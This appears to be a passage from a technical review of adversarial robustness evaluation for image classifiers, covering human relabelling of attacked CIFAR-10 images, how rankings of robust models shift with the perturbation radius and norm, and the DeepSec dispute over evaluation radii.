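A plateau below 100% could mean that the formula is wrong, that this kind of training has a limit, or that some test images no longer match their labels after an attack alters them. To check the last possibility, Bartoldson and colleagues collected the 2,629 images on which their best network failed under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team labelled all of the altered images in batches of 100, marking their confidence in each answer as low or higher, and then did the same for the originals. GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, also labelled the altered images.

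The three people labelled about 64% of the altered images correctly on average, and GPT-4 labelled 44% correctly. Each person did at least 21% worse than on the original images. If the people and GPT-4 labelled all the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46% on average for the people and 85.31% for GPT-4.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as still valid if two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one rater gave it with higher confidence. This lenient rule left 1,902 valid images and 727 invalid ones. For 39% of the invalid images, or about 284, most raters gave the same wrong label as the network. These images seemed to show an object of another class, such as a bird where the original had a cat. The other invalid images no longer showed anything clearly.

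The 727 invalid images make up 7.3% of the test set, while human accuracy of 90.46% implies an error rate of 9.5%. The error rate is higher because one rater can mislabel an image that the rule still accepts.

Removing the invalid images changes the network's score. Of the 10,000 test images, 10,000 − 727 = 9,273 remain. The network was right on 7,371 of them, so its accuracy becomes

$$\frac{7{,}371}{9{,}273}=79.49\%$$

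instead of 73.71%. The estimate for people rises from 90.46% to 96.46%.

### How far to trust the human estimate

The raters were three colleagues who knew the dataset and worked on the project. They also knew that the images were perturbed, which may have made them more careful than other people or more likely to doubt what they saw. Three people are too few to show how much raters vary, which Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

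The estimate of 90.46% for the full test set assumes that people would label the other 7,371 images correctly, which nobody checked. If they labelled 95% of them correctly, the estimate would fall to about 87%. The network might also have made errors of excessive invariance on some of these images, keeping a label that no longer fitted.

The attack did not cause all of the human errors. The raters also made mistakes on the originals, which were harder than average, since the network had misclassified 632 of them without any perturbation. The reported drop implies that people got between 11% and 15% of the originals wrong, so perhaps a third of their errors on the altered images would have happened anyway. Some of the invalid images may also have been hard to recognise before the attack.

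The corrected score of 79.49% may also overstate the network's robustness, because the raters judged only the one altered version of each image that AutoAttack supplied. If that version of a horse looks like a dog, another perturbation in the same box might still fool the network while leaving a clear horse. Some of the 727 images dropped as invalid could therefore be genuine failures. The set of invalid images is also specific to this network, so a fair comparison with another network would require someone to judge the images that fooled that one as well.

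The 90.46% also doesn't measure how robust people are, because the attack targeted one network and the raters only judged the images that fooled it. An attack that could follow the "gradients" of human vision would presumably fool people more often, as Bartoldson and colleagues point out. The close match between the human estimate and the predicted plateau, where a certain way of training would stop improving, may therefore be partly a coincidence.

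No stronger attack listed on RobustBench has lowered the network's robust accuracy of 73.71%. Bartoldson and colleagues put some of the images in a public online quiz to gather more answers, but no estimate from a larger group of people seems to have appeared. Despite these doubts, at least two of three careful viewers saw the same wrong class as the network for roughly 3% of the test set, which suggests that ε*(x) is at most 8/255 for many of those images.

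### Why the attacked model matters

The smallest perturbation that changes an image's correct label does not depend on the model being tested. But a test includes only the perturbations that the attack produces, and the attack follows the model's gradients. AutoAttack at 8/255 makes changes that look like noise when it attacks an ordinary network, and people still recognise the object. The same attack at the same radius often adds features of another class when the network is robust.

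Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested this difference. They attacked four versions of ResNet-50, a common image classifier. One had ordinary training, and the others had adversarial training at L2 radii of 1, 3 and 10. The photographs were 224×224 pixels and came from nine groups of ImageNet classes, such as dogs, birds and crabs. The 119 participants, recruited online, saw each altered picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of the nine groups.

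With perturbations of L2 norm 30 from the network trained at radius 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original class. Perturbations of the same size from the ordinary network had hardly any effect. Gaziv and colleagues also aimed the attack at particular classes, for example to turn a dog into a crab or a fish. People chose the intended class 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. Blending the photograph with a real picture of the intended class, within the same limit, did not work.

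Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference in follow-up tests, which suggests that people weren't just missing details because they saw the images briefly. (By contrast, Bartoldson and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which attacks on ordinary networks fooled people only when they had too little time.) The size of the perturbations is a bigger obstacle than viewing time to applying the result to 8/255. On a 224×224 photograph, an L2 norm of 30 is equivalent to changing every colour value by about 20/255, while changing every value by 8/255 gives a norm of only about 12. Gaziv and colleagues judged L∞ perturbations only by eye, and found their effect comparable.

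A plausible explanation is that adversarial training makes the network ignore most of the faint patterns that affect an ordinary network but mean nothing to people. An attack on an ordinary network needs only a few of these patterns. After adversarial training, an attacker has to alter something that people also use, such as the outline of a muzzle or the texture of feathers. The overlap is only partial, because even with the network trained at radius 3, people typically needed about twice as much perturbation as a similar network to change their answers as often. The network trained at radius 10 produced perturbations that disrupted people less at a given size than those from the radius 3 network, so more adversarial training does not always improve the match.

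A test at 8/255 may therefore become less fair as models improve, because a larger share of the failures may be on images whose correct label has changed. When a weak model fails, the altered image usually still shows the original object, so the model is wrong. For the same reason, ordinary networks are poor tools for estimating ε*(x). An attack can fool one without making a horse look like a dog, so a horse that still looks like a horse after the attack doesn't show that a perturbation of that size couldn't change the correct label.

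Fort attacked the multi-resolution defence "Ensemble everything everywhere" with perturbations within the standard radius of 8/255. He showed two of the resulting images in an informal demonstration at an EPFL lecture in November 2024. The attack had changed the model's answer from house to road for one image and from sea to mountain for the other, and the audience mostly chose road and mountain too.

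Fort's demonstration is weak evidence. He picked the two images and gave the audience a limited set of classes to choose from. He reports no vote counts and no answers for the unaltered photographs, which the audience might also have misread. None of the four classes is in CIFAR-10. The demonstration is consistent with the results of Bartoldson and colleagues but adds little to them. Fort says successful attacks affected human perception in this way "not infrequently", but a count would be needed to show how often.

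### How closely do robust models match human perception?

Three papers from 2026 suggest that robust models still divide images into classes very differently from people, even if attacks on these models sometimes change what people see.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how much of the space of possible images a network assigns to each class. For a class such as "cat", they started from many random noise images and changed each one until the network gave "cat" a probability above 90%. They then estimated how many independent directions the resulting images varied in. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance along direction j, their main estimate is

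$$d=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

The estimated dimension equals 3,072 if the images vary equally in all 3,072 directions, and 1 if they vary in only one. It was about 3,060 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, about 250 for the most robust networks, and about 10 for real photographs of a class. Across 18 networks, higher robust accuracy correlated with lower dimension.

Networks confidently assign vastly more images to a class than people would. Salvatore and colleagues call this "exponential misalignment" because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension. If the "cat" region of an ordinary network fills almost the whole space of images, every photograph of a dog lies close to it, and a small, meaningless change is enough to move the photograph into that region. Most of the images the researchers generated looked like noise. Recognisable animals appeared only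 in the most robust networks, and only for the classes with the lowest dimensions. For a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, they were horses, dogs and deer.

The size of the gap depends on how it was measured. An ordinary network classifies random noise as a cat after only a tiny change, so the finished images are still mostly the original noise, which varies in all directions. Real photographs of cats are also only some of the images that people would call a cat, which include drawings and pictures covered in static. The comparison of 250 with 10 therefore probably overstates the difference between the best networks and people. The ranking of the networks is more convincing, and it agrees with the finding that attacks on robust networks are more likely to produce something recognisable.

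*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) compared robust ImageNet models with people on images designed to make the models disagree. An image generator produced 1,008 pictures that one robust model confidently assigned to one class and a second model to another, such as lion and garbage truck. Sixty people then chose between the two classes. The other participants' majority choice matched a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The four models used to create the disagreements matched it 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, no better than chance.

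Part of this result follows from the design. The two models behind each picture always gave opposite answers, so exactly one of them matched each person, and average agreement over all four models had to be 50%. The experiment could have shown that one model usually agreed with people, but it didn't. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues found no sign that the models with higher robust accuracy in this group agreed with people more often.

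This is consistent with the models' robust accuracy, which is measured only within small boxes around real photographs, and most of the generated pictures presumably lie outside those boxes. But it does mean that a high score within the boxes gives little information about where a model's decision boundaries lie outside them. A larger radius extends the boxes into some of that space.

Borji looked for excessive invariance on CIFAR-10 itself. His attack reverses the usual one, changing an image by at least a given L2 norm while keeping the network's original answer. The five people in his pilot study named the objects or chose "cannot tell", and they also saw images with random noise of the same size. The table's second column converts each L2 norm into an equal change to every colour value.

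| L2 norm | Equal change per value | People correct, Borji's attack | People correct, random noise | "Cannot tell", Borji's attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 85% | 85% | 7% |
| 2.5 | 12/255 | 88% | 81% | 0% |
| 5 | 23/255 | 63% | 50% | 11% |
| 8 | 37/255 | 37% | 44% | 37% |
| 12 | 55/255 | 9% | 8% | 78% |
| 16 | 74/255 | 8% | 5% | 83% |

The network gave the original label for every altered image, with a confidence of almost 100%. Each percentage for the attack is based on only 12 to 23 answers (40 for the unaltered images), so the differences between the attack and random noise could easily be chance, but the general decline is too steep to be.

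At the largest perturbation sizes, people mostly saw no object. These images have not reached ε*(x), which requires a new class, but they are still invalid because "horse" does not correctly describe coloured static. The images that fooled Bartoldson and colleagues' network show that an attack that pushes an image towards another class, such as dog, can make the original label wrong with a much smaller change. Adversarial training did not make networks more likely to drop the original label. Borji's attack also succeeded on every image against an adversarially trained network with 45% accuracy under PGD.

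## Does the choice of radius change which model looks more robust?

A model that looks more robust than another at 8/255 can look less robust at 1/255 or 16/255. To see how, let d(x) be the L∞ norm of the smallest perturbation that makes a given model mislabel image x, with d(x) = 0 if the model already gets the unaltered image wrong. An image counts as robust at radius ε exactly when d(x) is larger than ε, so over n test images

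$$\text{robust accuracy}(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[d(x_i)>\varepsilon\big]$$

The plot of this quantity against ε is the model's robustness curve. It starts at clean accuracy and steps down each time ε reaches the d(x) of another image. (Some papers plot the error instead, which rises with ε.) Attacks find only an upper bound on each d(x), so a measured curve may lie above the true one.

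A published score is one point on this curve. The best network of Bartoldson and colleagues has 73.71% accuracy at 8/255, but we can't tell from that score whether its accuracy at 12/255 would be 65% or 30%. The score doesn't measure how far beyond 8/255 the perturbation must grow before the network misclassifies the images it still gets right.

### Five networks at three radii

In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) measured the curves of five published CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture but different training. The training methods were ordinary training, adversarial training, KW (Wong and Kolter's loss, which gives a provable guarantee) and two versions of maximum margin regularisation (MMR), which pushes the decision boundary away from the training images. The table gives the error under PGD, so lower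 is better.

| Training | Error at 1/255 | Error at 4/255 | Error at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60% | 99% | 100% |
| Adversarial training | 38% | 68% | 92% |
| KW | 43% | 57% | 73% |
| MMR with adversarial training | 42% | 63% | 84% |
| MMR for several norms | 54% | 74% | 91% |

Adversarial training has the lowest error of the five networks at 1/255. At 4/255, two of the other robust networks have lower error, and at 8/255 it has the highest error of the four robust networks. KW moves from third place to first over the same range. Papers on CIFAR-10 regularly use radii in this range, so an advocate of either method could have picked a common radius at which that method ranks first.

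PGD may have missed some errors, since Risse and colleagues ran it with a software library's default settings. But for KW to fall behind adversarial training at 8/255, a better attack would have to fool the KW network on at least another 19% of the test images, and on more if it also fooled the adversarially trained network more often. That seems unlikely, though not impossible.

These networks are small and old, with two convolutional layers and two fully connected layers each. Even KW classifies only 27% of images correctly at 8/255. Some of the networks were also tested at radii much larger than those they were trained for. MMR with adversarial training, for example, used a training radius of 2/255, a quarter of the largest radius in the table.

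### How curves cross

Risse and colleagues explain the effect with a toy dataset that two classifiers separate perfectly. One classifier has a smooth boundary, with half the points within ε of it and the other half more than 2ε away. The other has a wavy boundary, and every point lies between ε and 2ε from it. When the radius increases from ε to 2ε, the smooth classifier's error stays at 50%, while the wavy one's rises from 0% to 100%.

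They also prove that the order can switch any number of times. For any two finite sets of radii with no radius in common, there is a dataset and a pair of classifiers such that the first classifier has the lower error at every radius in one set, and the second has the lower error at every radius in the other.

The construction needs only points on a number line. Suppose we want classifier A to be more robust at radii 4 and 16, and classifier B at 8 and 32. A's boundary is at −32 and B's is at +32. Four points of one class lie to the left of A's boundary, at distances 6, 6, 24 and 24. Three points of the other class lie to the right of B's boundary, at distances 2, 12 and 12. Both classifiers label all seven points correctly. An attacker with a radius of 32 or less can push the left-hand points only across A's boundary and the right-hand points only across B's, so the two error counts rise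 independently.

| Radius | A's errors | B's errors |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| 8 | 2 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| 16 | 2 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| 32 | 4 of 7 | 3 of 7 |

The proof means that a ranking of models at one radius, or at a few radii, isn't guaranteed to hold at another, but it doesn't show that rankings of real image classifiers are this unreliable.

### Crossings in larger and newer models

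Dong and colleagues found that two well-known CIFAR-10 models change rank as the radius grows, although they share an architecture and a training radius of 8/255. One was the Mądry group's adversarially trained network, and the other used TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against stability under attack. At 8/255, TRADES led by 56.8% to 48.3% under an iterative attack much like PGD. It was still more accurate at 0.05 (about 13/255) but less accurate at 0.15 (about 38/255). The ranking therefore reverses well above the standard radius, where both models already fail on more than half the images.

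Different training radii more easily explain why some models' accuracy curves cross. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, ran AutoAttack on 55 ImageNet models. One ResNet-152, adversarially trained at 4/255, had 46.7% accuracy at that radius. Another ResNet-152, with extra denoising layers and adversarially trained at 16/255, had 41.0% accuracy at 4/255 but was more accurate than the first at 8/255.

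Liu and colleagues also attribute a disagreement between two earlier papers to the different radii used in their tests. One paper reported that Transformers, which relate distant parts of an image through a mechanism called attention, were more robust than convolutional networks, while the other found no advantage for Transformers.

Most of the adversarially trained models in the benchmark ranked in a similar order as the radius grew. Changing one network's training recipe, for example by adding data augmentation or averaging the parameters over time, produced nearly parallel curves of accuracy against radius. Comparing models at a single radius is therefore probably safer when they are variants of one recipe than when they differ in training method or training radius.

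In the newest large comparison, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, used AutoAttack to rank 20 robust CIFAR-10 models and 10 robust ImageNet models at ten L∞ radii, with 1,000 images for each test. Every ImageNet model changed rank by at least two places within that range. Counting rank changes can exaggerate the effect of the radius, because at very large radii every model's robust accuracy is close to 0% and a few images can decide the order.

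Scionis and colleagues report just one pair of models whose L∞ order flips only beyond the standard radius, and it is on ImageNet. Their tables imply that other L∞ curves also cross. On CIFAR-10, a network by Gowal and colleagues had 66.5% accuracy at 8/255, behind networks by Cui and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, both at 67.8%. Yet the area under its whole curve was about 5% larger than theirs, so its accuracy must have been higher at some other radius. The gap at 8/255 was 13 images out of 1,000, so the top of the ranking there was close to a tie.

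### Overfitting to a radius

A training method that targets one radius does not optimize for robustness at larger ones. Suppose training moves the decision boundary so that many images sit 8.5/255 away from it. All of them count as robust at 8/255, but an attacker allowed 9/255 can break every one. The robustness curve of such a model falls gently up to the training radius, then bends and falls steeply.

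Risse and colleagues found bends of this kind near the training radius of 0.1 in two networks, one trained on MNIST and one on Fashion-MNIST. They call this a possible sign of overfitting to the radius. The curves for CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs, with training radii of 2/255 and 4/255, had no such bend.

A model that is robust only up to its training radius has done what its training required, so a bend in its accuracy curve doesn't prove a fault. But its score at one radius isn't evidence of robustness in general. The two Fashion-MNIST networks that Durgule compared have similar accuracy at a radius of 0.1, but at 0.2 the one trained for 0.1 loses nearly all its accuracy, while the one trained for 0.2 keeps most of it.

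Measuring robust accuracy across the whole range of radii makes overfitting to the training radius easy to spot, though it doesn't prevent it. Even one additional test slightly above that radius, say at 10/255, would reveal a sharp drop.

### The DeepSec dispute

In 2019, researchers argued about how far beyond its training radius a model can fairly be tested. DeepSec, a platform by Ling and colleagues for comparing attacks and defences, had just appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. It tested CIFAR-10 defences at radii of 0.1 and 0.2, and some of its experiments went up to 0.6.

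Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform*, objected that 0.1 and 0.2 are about three and six times the usual radius, and that 0.5 lets an attacker turn any image solid grey. At 0.6 the attacker can produce a faint version of a different picture. He also objected that DeepSec ignored the limits developers had set for their own defences. The Mądry group, for example, had designed its CIFAR-10 model for perturbations of up to 0.031.

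The argument had begun a few months earlier, when Carlini opened a thread on DeepSec's code page titled *Epsilon values studied are too large to be meaningful* (2019). The maintainer replied that the literature had no standard value, that related papers used radii from 0 to 32 steps, and that Goodfellow and colleagues had used 0.1 on CIFAR-10. He said that the radii above 0.1 were only for comparison, and that the table that went up to 0.6 came from a simple test of whether larger FGSM perturbations are easier to detect.

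Carlini replied by going through recent papers. Most used a radius of 8 steps or fewer, and those that went as high as 32 covered a range of radii. He approved of testing a range, because it is useful to know that accuracy falls to 0% when the radius becomes very large. He objected to choosing a single large value, because a model trained for a radius of 8 steps should not be compared with others at 32. (DeepSec's radius of 0.1 is actually 25.5 steps.) He asked twice more for a justification of 0.6, and the thread ends without one.

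Carlini is right that a defence's developers can be held only to the claims they made, so a model's failure at 0.1 does not refute a claim of robustness at 0.031. But somebody choosing a model for use against stronger attackers has good reason to ask which one holds up best at 0.1. Dong and colleagues also tested many models outside their intended conditions. They listed those conditions for each model and said that they were not trying to contradict the original results, which meets Carlini's demand that evaluators state openly when they depart from a defence's threat model.

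DeepSec had worse problems than its radius, and repeating its comparison at 8/255 would not have made the ranking reliable. Carlini found that Ling and colleagues had made their adversarial images on an undefended network and then tested the defended networks on those same images. They had also averaged over attacks instead of taking the most successful one, and had trained their copy of the Mądry group's method for 20 passes through the data, when it needs 83. On MNIST, their attack succeeded less often at a radius of 0.6 than at 0.2, which is a sign of a faulty attack.

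### One radius, several, or the whole curve?

Most papers of that period reported little of the curve. Risse and colleagues counted 22 papers on adversarial robustness at three leading machine learning conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve gave results for a single radius, five for a few radii, and five for many.

Testing at even one radius can take a lot of computation. Scionis and colleagues measured this in passes through the network, counting forward and backward passes separately. At 8/255, AutoAttack needed fewer than 200 passes per image for the weakest CIFAR-10 models and almost 6,700 for one of the strongest, because it keeps attacking an image until one attack succeeds or all have failed.

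Testing at several radii takes less computation if the tester starts with the smallest. Every perturbation that succeeds there also counts at the larger radii, so only the surviving images need another attack. The exact radius where a ranking changes can still be unclear. In the comparison of five networks, adversarial training and KW swap places between 1/255 and 4/255, but tests at those two radii don't show whether the swap happens at 1.5/255 or 3.5/255.

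One of the two main ways to get the whole curve of accuracy against radius is to run a binary search on each image. Dong and colleagues did this by attacking at one radius, then trying a smaller one if the attack succeeded or a larger one if it failed. With 20 steps per attack, ten rounds of search take 200 steps. The method assumes that an attack that works at one radius would also work at any larger one. Any perturbation allowed at a smaller radius is also allowed at a larger one, but a badly tuned attack can succeed at 8/255 and fail at 64/255, as happened with the ballot networks.

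Scionis and colleagues instead used attacks that look directly for the smallest successful perturbation. One adapts Auto-PGD so that the radius shrinks after each success and grows after each failure. They combined several such attacks into sets that use up to 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes per image. Producing the whole curve with the largest set takes about twice as much computation as one AutoAttack score for a strong model, and many times as much for a weak one.

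The whole curve was slightly less accurate at the standard radius. Under L∞, the largest set of attacks matched or beat AutoAttack at that radius on only 13 of the 30 models, though AutoAttack's average lead on models not used to design the set was 0.2 points. All the attacks in the set use gradients, so they can also fail on models with gradient masking.

A robust accuracy curve measured with little computation is sometimes enough to reject a model, because more computation can only lower the curve. In an example from Scionis and colleagues, one model's curve after 4,000 passes was already entirely below another's after 12,000, so running another 8,000 passes on the first model could not have changed their order.

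### Single numbers that summarise the curve

The median smallest perturbation is the radius at which accuracy falls to 50%, if images that the model gets wrong without an attack count as 0. It needs no choice of radius, but it too is only one point on the curve. Dong and colleagues reported it alongside accuracy at 8/255, and two CIFAR-10 defences, Convex and RSE, rank differently on the two measures. Convex is a certified defence trained at a radius of 2/255, and RSE adds random noise inside the network and averages the predictions.

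| Defence | Clean accuracy | Median smallest perturbation | Accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSE | 86.1% | 0.018 (4.6/255) | 23.5% |
| Convex | 66.3% | 0.016 (4.1/255) | 34.3% |

RSE starts 20 points higher and falls to 50% accuracy at a larger radius than Convex does. It then loses accuracy faster, and by 8/255 Convex leads by 11 points. These figures come from the iterative attack in the earlier comparison with TRADES. Two of the other three white-box attacks showed the same reversal. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that some attack papers report the median perturbation size and others the success rate at a fixed radius, which makes results hard to compare across papers.

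Another option is the area under the accuracy curve, which equals the average of d(x) over the test images. Scionis and colleagues turn it into a score between 0 and 1, the Defense Optimality Index (DOI):

$$\mathrm{DOI}(f)=\frac{\sum_i d_f(x_i)}{\sum_i \max_g d_g(x_i)}$$

For each image, the denominator uses the largest d(x) of any model in the comparison. A model scores 1 only if it matches that maximum on every image. Adding a model to the group can therefore change every other model's score, so Scionis and colleagues fix the group and publish it.

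The index that Scionis and colleagues present as a ranking free of any choice of radius still makes one implicitly, because averaging gives every step of radius the same weight. An image whose prediction first changes at 40/255 adds five times as much as one whose prediction changes at 8/255. The index also has no upper cut-off, so it rewards a model for keeping the original label at radii where people may no longer agree with it. Scionis and colleagues warn that the area doesn't show whether a model is strong at small radii or at large ones. A year earlier, Cinà and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, had noted that areas aren't fairly comparable between models with different clean accuracy.

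### Which radii matter?

The choice of radius changes which model looks more robust only when their curves of robust accuracy against radius cross. Someone then has to decide which radii matter, and the curves provide no basis for that decision.

Risse and colleagues suggest using the distance between images of different classes as a guide to the size of the radius. In samples of each dataset, the smallest such L∞ distance was 0.88 for MNIST, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for the traffic signs. A radius of 0.3 may thus be reasonable for handwritten digits but far too large for traffic signs. The guide is loose for CIFAR-10, because the 0.27 figure comes from a sample of 10,000 images that did not include the closer pair found by Yang and colleagues, and because people already reject some labels at a radius of 8/255, far below either distance.

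What people see in the altered images is a better guide, and by that standard, some crossings matter more than others. TRADES and the Mądry group's network swap ranks somewhere between 13/255 and 38/255. A user who trusts the original labels only up to about 8/255 can ignore that crossing and choose TRADES. Adversarial training and KW swap ranks between 1/255 and 4/255, where the labels are much less in doubt, so choosing between them depends on how large a perturbation the user expects from an attacker.

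## Does the choice of norm change the comparison?

A network can rank first among twenty robust CIFAR-10 models under the L∞ norm and sixteenth under L2. Each norm allows a different kind of change to the image, and training against one kind gives uneven protection against the others.

### The shapes of the allowed sets

At the usual CIFAR-10 radii, none of the three sets of allowed perturbations contains another. An L∞ attacker can move an image more than three times as far in straight-line distance as an L2 attacker can, but the L2 attacker can change a single colour value by about 16 times the L∞ limit.

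For d colour values, the norms obey

$$\|\delta\|_\infty\le\|\delta\|_2\le\sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_\infty,\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\|\delta\|_1\le d\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an L2 ball contains the whole L∞ box only if its radius is at least √3072 ≈ 55 times the L∞ radius. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (Croce and Hein, 2021) gives the corresponding limit for L1. For an L∞ radius of 8/255, the L1 radius must be at least about 96, eight times the usual 12.

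The next table compares the sets as the L∞ radius grows. A corner of the box is an image in which every value has changed by the full radius. The last two columns give the number of values that an attacker with the usual L2 or L1 radius could change by the same amount.

| L∞ radius | L2 norm of a corner | L1 norm of a corner | Values within reach at L2 0.5 | Values within reach at L1 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
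| 8/255 | 1.74 | 96 | 254 | 382 |
| 16/255 | 3.48 | 193 | 63 | 191 |
| 32/255 | 6.96 | 386 | 15 | 95 |

Even at a radius of 32/255, the L∞ ball does not contain the L2 ball usually used for CIFAR-10, which has radius 0.5. The L∞ radius would have to reach 127.5/255, which is large enough for an attacker to turn every image uniformly grey.

### Which changes each norm favours

Suppose again that a classifier's score is a weighted sum of the colour values, with weights $w_i$. Leaving aside the clipping to valid colours, an attacker with radius ε can shift the score by at most

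$$\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|\ \ (L_\infty),\qquad \varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}\ \ (L_2),\qquad \varepsilon\max_i|w_i|\ \ (L_1)$$

If all 3,072 weights have the same size m, the L∞ attacker can shift the score most at the usual radii, by about 96m, compared with 28m for L2 and 12m for L1. If the whole score depends on one colour value with weight w, the L∞ attacker can shift it by only 0.03w and the L2 attacker by 0.5w. The L1 attacker can shift it by up to w, because the radius of 12 allows that value to cross the full colour range. L∞ attacks are thus better at exploiting many weak cues, and L1 attacks at exploiting a few strong ones.

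The attack step also depends on the norm. Under L1, the step that raises the loss fastest changes only the colour value with the largest gradient. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found this far too slow and built an attack called SLIDE, which at each step changes a chosen percentage of the colour values, picking those with the largest gradients. A fourth measure, L0, counts how many values change, regardless of by how much, so an L0 attacker may move a few values all the way from minimum to maximum.

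### Robustness under one norm can rule out robustness under another

Tramèr and Boneh proved that in one simple task no classifier can withstand both L∞ and L1 attacks. The label is +1 or −1, and one strong feature usually equals it. Many weak features are mostly noise, but their averages are shifted slightly towards the label, by η.

An L∞ attacker with radius 2η can make all the weak features lean toward the wrong class. An L1 attacker with radius 2 can flip the strong feature instead. After the L∞ attack, an example of class +1 has a strong feature that points to +1 and weak features that lean toward −1. An example of class −1 looks the same after the L1 attack. No classifier can tell the two cases apart, so any classifier's error rates under the two attacks add up to at least 100%, which is no better than always answering +1.

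Tramèr and Boneh stress that real data are much more complicated, and on CIFAR-10 they found a milder conflict between the norms, using radii of 4/255 for L∞ and 7.8 for L1. A network trained for L∞ had 71.0% accuracy under L∞ attacks but only 16.4% when the attacker could choose the more damaging norm for each image. A network trained on the more damaging attack for each image reached 61.1% against the same attacker. Without any conflict, 66.2% would have been possible.

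Experiments on MNIST show that testing under a second norm can produce misleadingly high robust accuracy. Networks trained for L∞ learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold. The gradient was 0 below that threshold, so PGD under L1 and L2 missed adversarial examples that gradient-free attacks found.

### How well does robustness transfer on CIFAR-10?

Croce and Hein trained a separate small network, a ResNet-18, for each of the three norms and tested each one under all three. The last row shows a network trained on the most damaging of the three attacks for each image.

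| Trained for | Clean | L∞ 8/255 | L2 0.5 | L1 12 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 84.0% | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| L2 | 88.9% | 27.3% | 68.7% | 25.3% | 20.9% |
| L1 | 85.9% | 22.1% | 64.9% | 59.5% | 22.1% |
| Most damaging norm | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% |

Each network trained against a single norm is the most accurate under attacks in that norm. The L∞ network keeps much of its accuracy under L2 attacks but almost none under L1. The network trained against all three norms is only 2.4 points less accurate under L∞ attacks than the L∞ network, so the conflict between norms is much less severe than in the artificial task.

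A larger network trained for L∞ can still be vulnerable to L1 attacks. A 2020 network by Gowal's group, trained for L∞, had 65.6% accuracy under L∞ attacks and 8.1% under L1 attacks. When Croce and Hein continued its training against L1 attacks for three passes through the data, L1 accuracy rose to 70.2% and L∞ accuracy fell to 33.9%. Three passes with a mixture of L1 and L∞ attacks instead gave 58.3% under L1 and 54.3% under L∞.

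They left L2 attacks out of that mixture because training against L1 and L∞ attacks should already give some robustness to L2 attacks. A linear classifier has a flat boundary, so if it classifies every point in the L1 and L∞ sets correctly, it also classifies every point between them correctly. The two sets alone contain an L2 ball of radius only 0.22, but including the points between them increases that radius to about 0.6. Real networks aren't linear, but the prediction roughly held. The network trained on the mixture reached 78.2% accuracy under L2 attacks at radius 0.5, against 81.7% for a network of the same design trained specifically for L2.

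### Do L1 attacks need large changes?

The low L1 scores of L∞-trained networks suggest that large changes to a few colour values do the damage. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested this by adding a cap on how far any single value could move while keeping the L1 radius fixed. They used a radius of 4 on CIFAR-10 and tried caps from 64/255 down to 2/255. They also measured how widely each perturbation was spread:

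$$S_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\|\delta\|_1^2}{\|\delta\|_2^2}$$

This equals k when k values change by the same amount and the rest don't change.

Ordinary networks were vulnerable even without large changes to any single value. Capping the largest change at 32/255 or lower preserved at least 95% of the attack's success in all 18 combinations of attack, network and dataset, with a median of 97%. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, Auto-PGD succeeded on 96.0% of images without a cap and on 92.7% with a cap of 16/255. Shirian and colleagues also compared capped and uncapped perturbations with equal L1 norms. The median peak was 0.06 with the cap and 0.31 without it, and the median spread was 90 values with the cap and 37 without it.

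Robust networks varied more. The most extreme was XCiT, a transformer trained for L∞, against which Auto-PGD kept 95% of its success only with no cap on how much each pixel could change. This fits the idea that L∞ training teaches a network to resist small changes everywhere but leaves it vulnerable to large local ones. But SLIDE kept at least 95% of its success against the same CIFAR-10 network with a cap of 64/255, so the result depends partly on the attack.

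The uncapped attacks also missed perturbations that would have worked. Against an ordinary ImageNet transformer, Auto-PGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and 78.8% with a cap of 32/255, even though the uncapped attack could have used every capped perturbation. Reporting capped success as a percentage of uncapped success can therefore understate how much a cap limits an attack.

### Four norms, four leaders

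Of the twenty CIFAR-10 models that Scionis and colleagues compared, a different one ranks first under each norm. The ranks below are based on the area under each model's robustness curve. Models are labeled by first author.

| Network | Trained for | L0 rank | L1 rank | L2 rank | L∞ rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong | L0 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Jiang | L1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| Rade | L2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
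| Gowal | L∞ | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| Maini | L1, L2 and L∞ | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |

The leading network under each norm had been trained for that norm. The comparison is just as lopsided at the usual radii. Under AutoAttack, the Gowal network has 66.5% accuracy for L∞ and 9.1% for L1, while the Jiang network has 35.5% for L∞ and 52.0% for L1.

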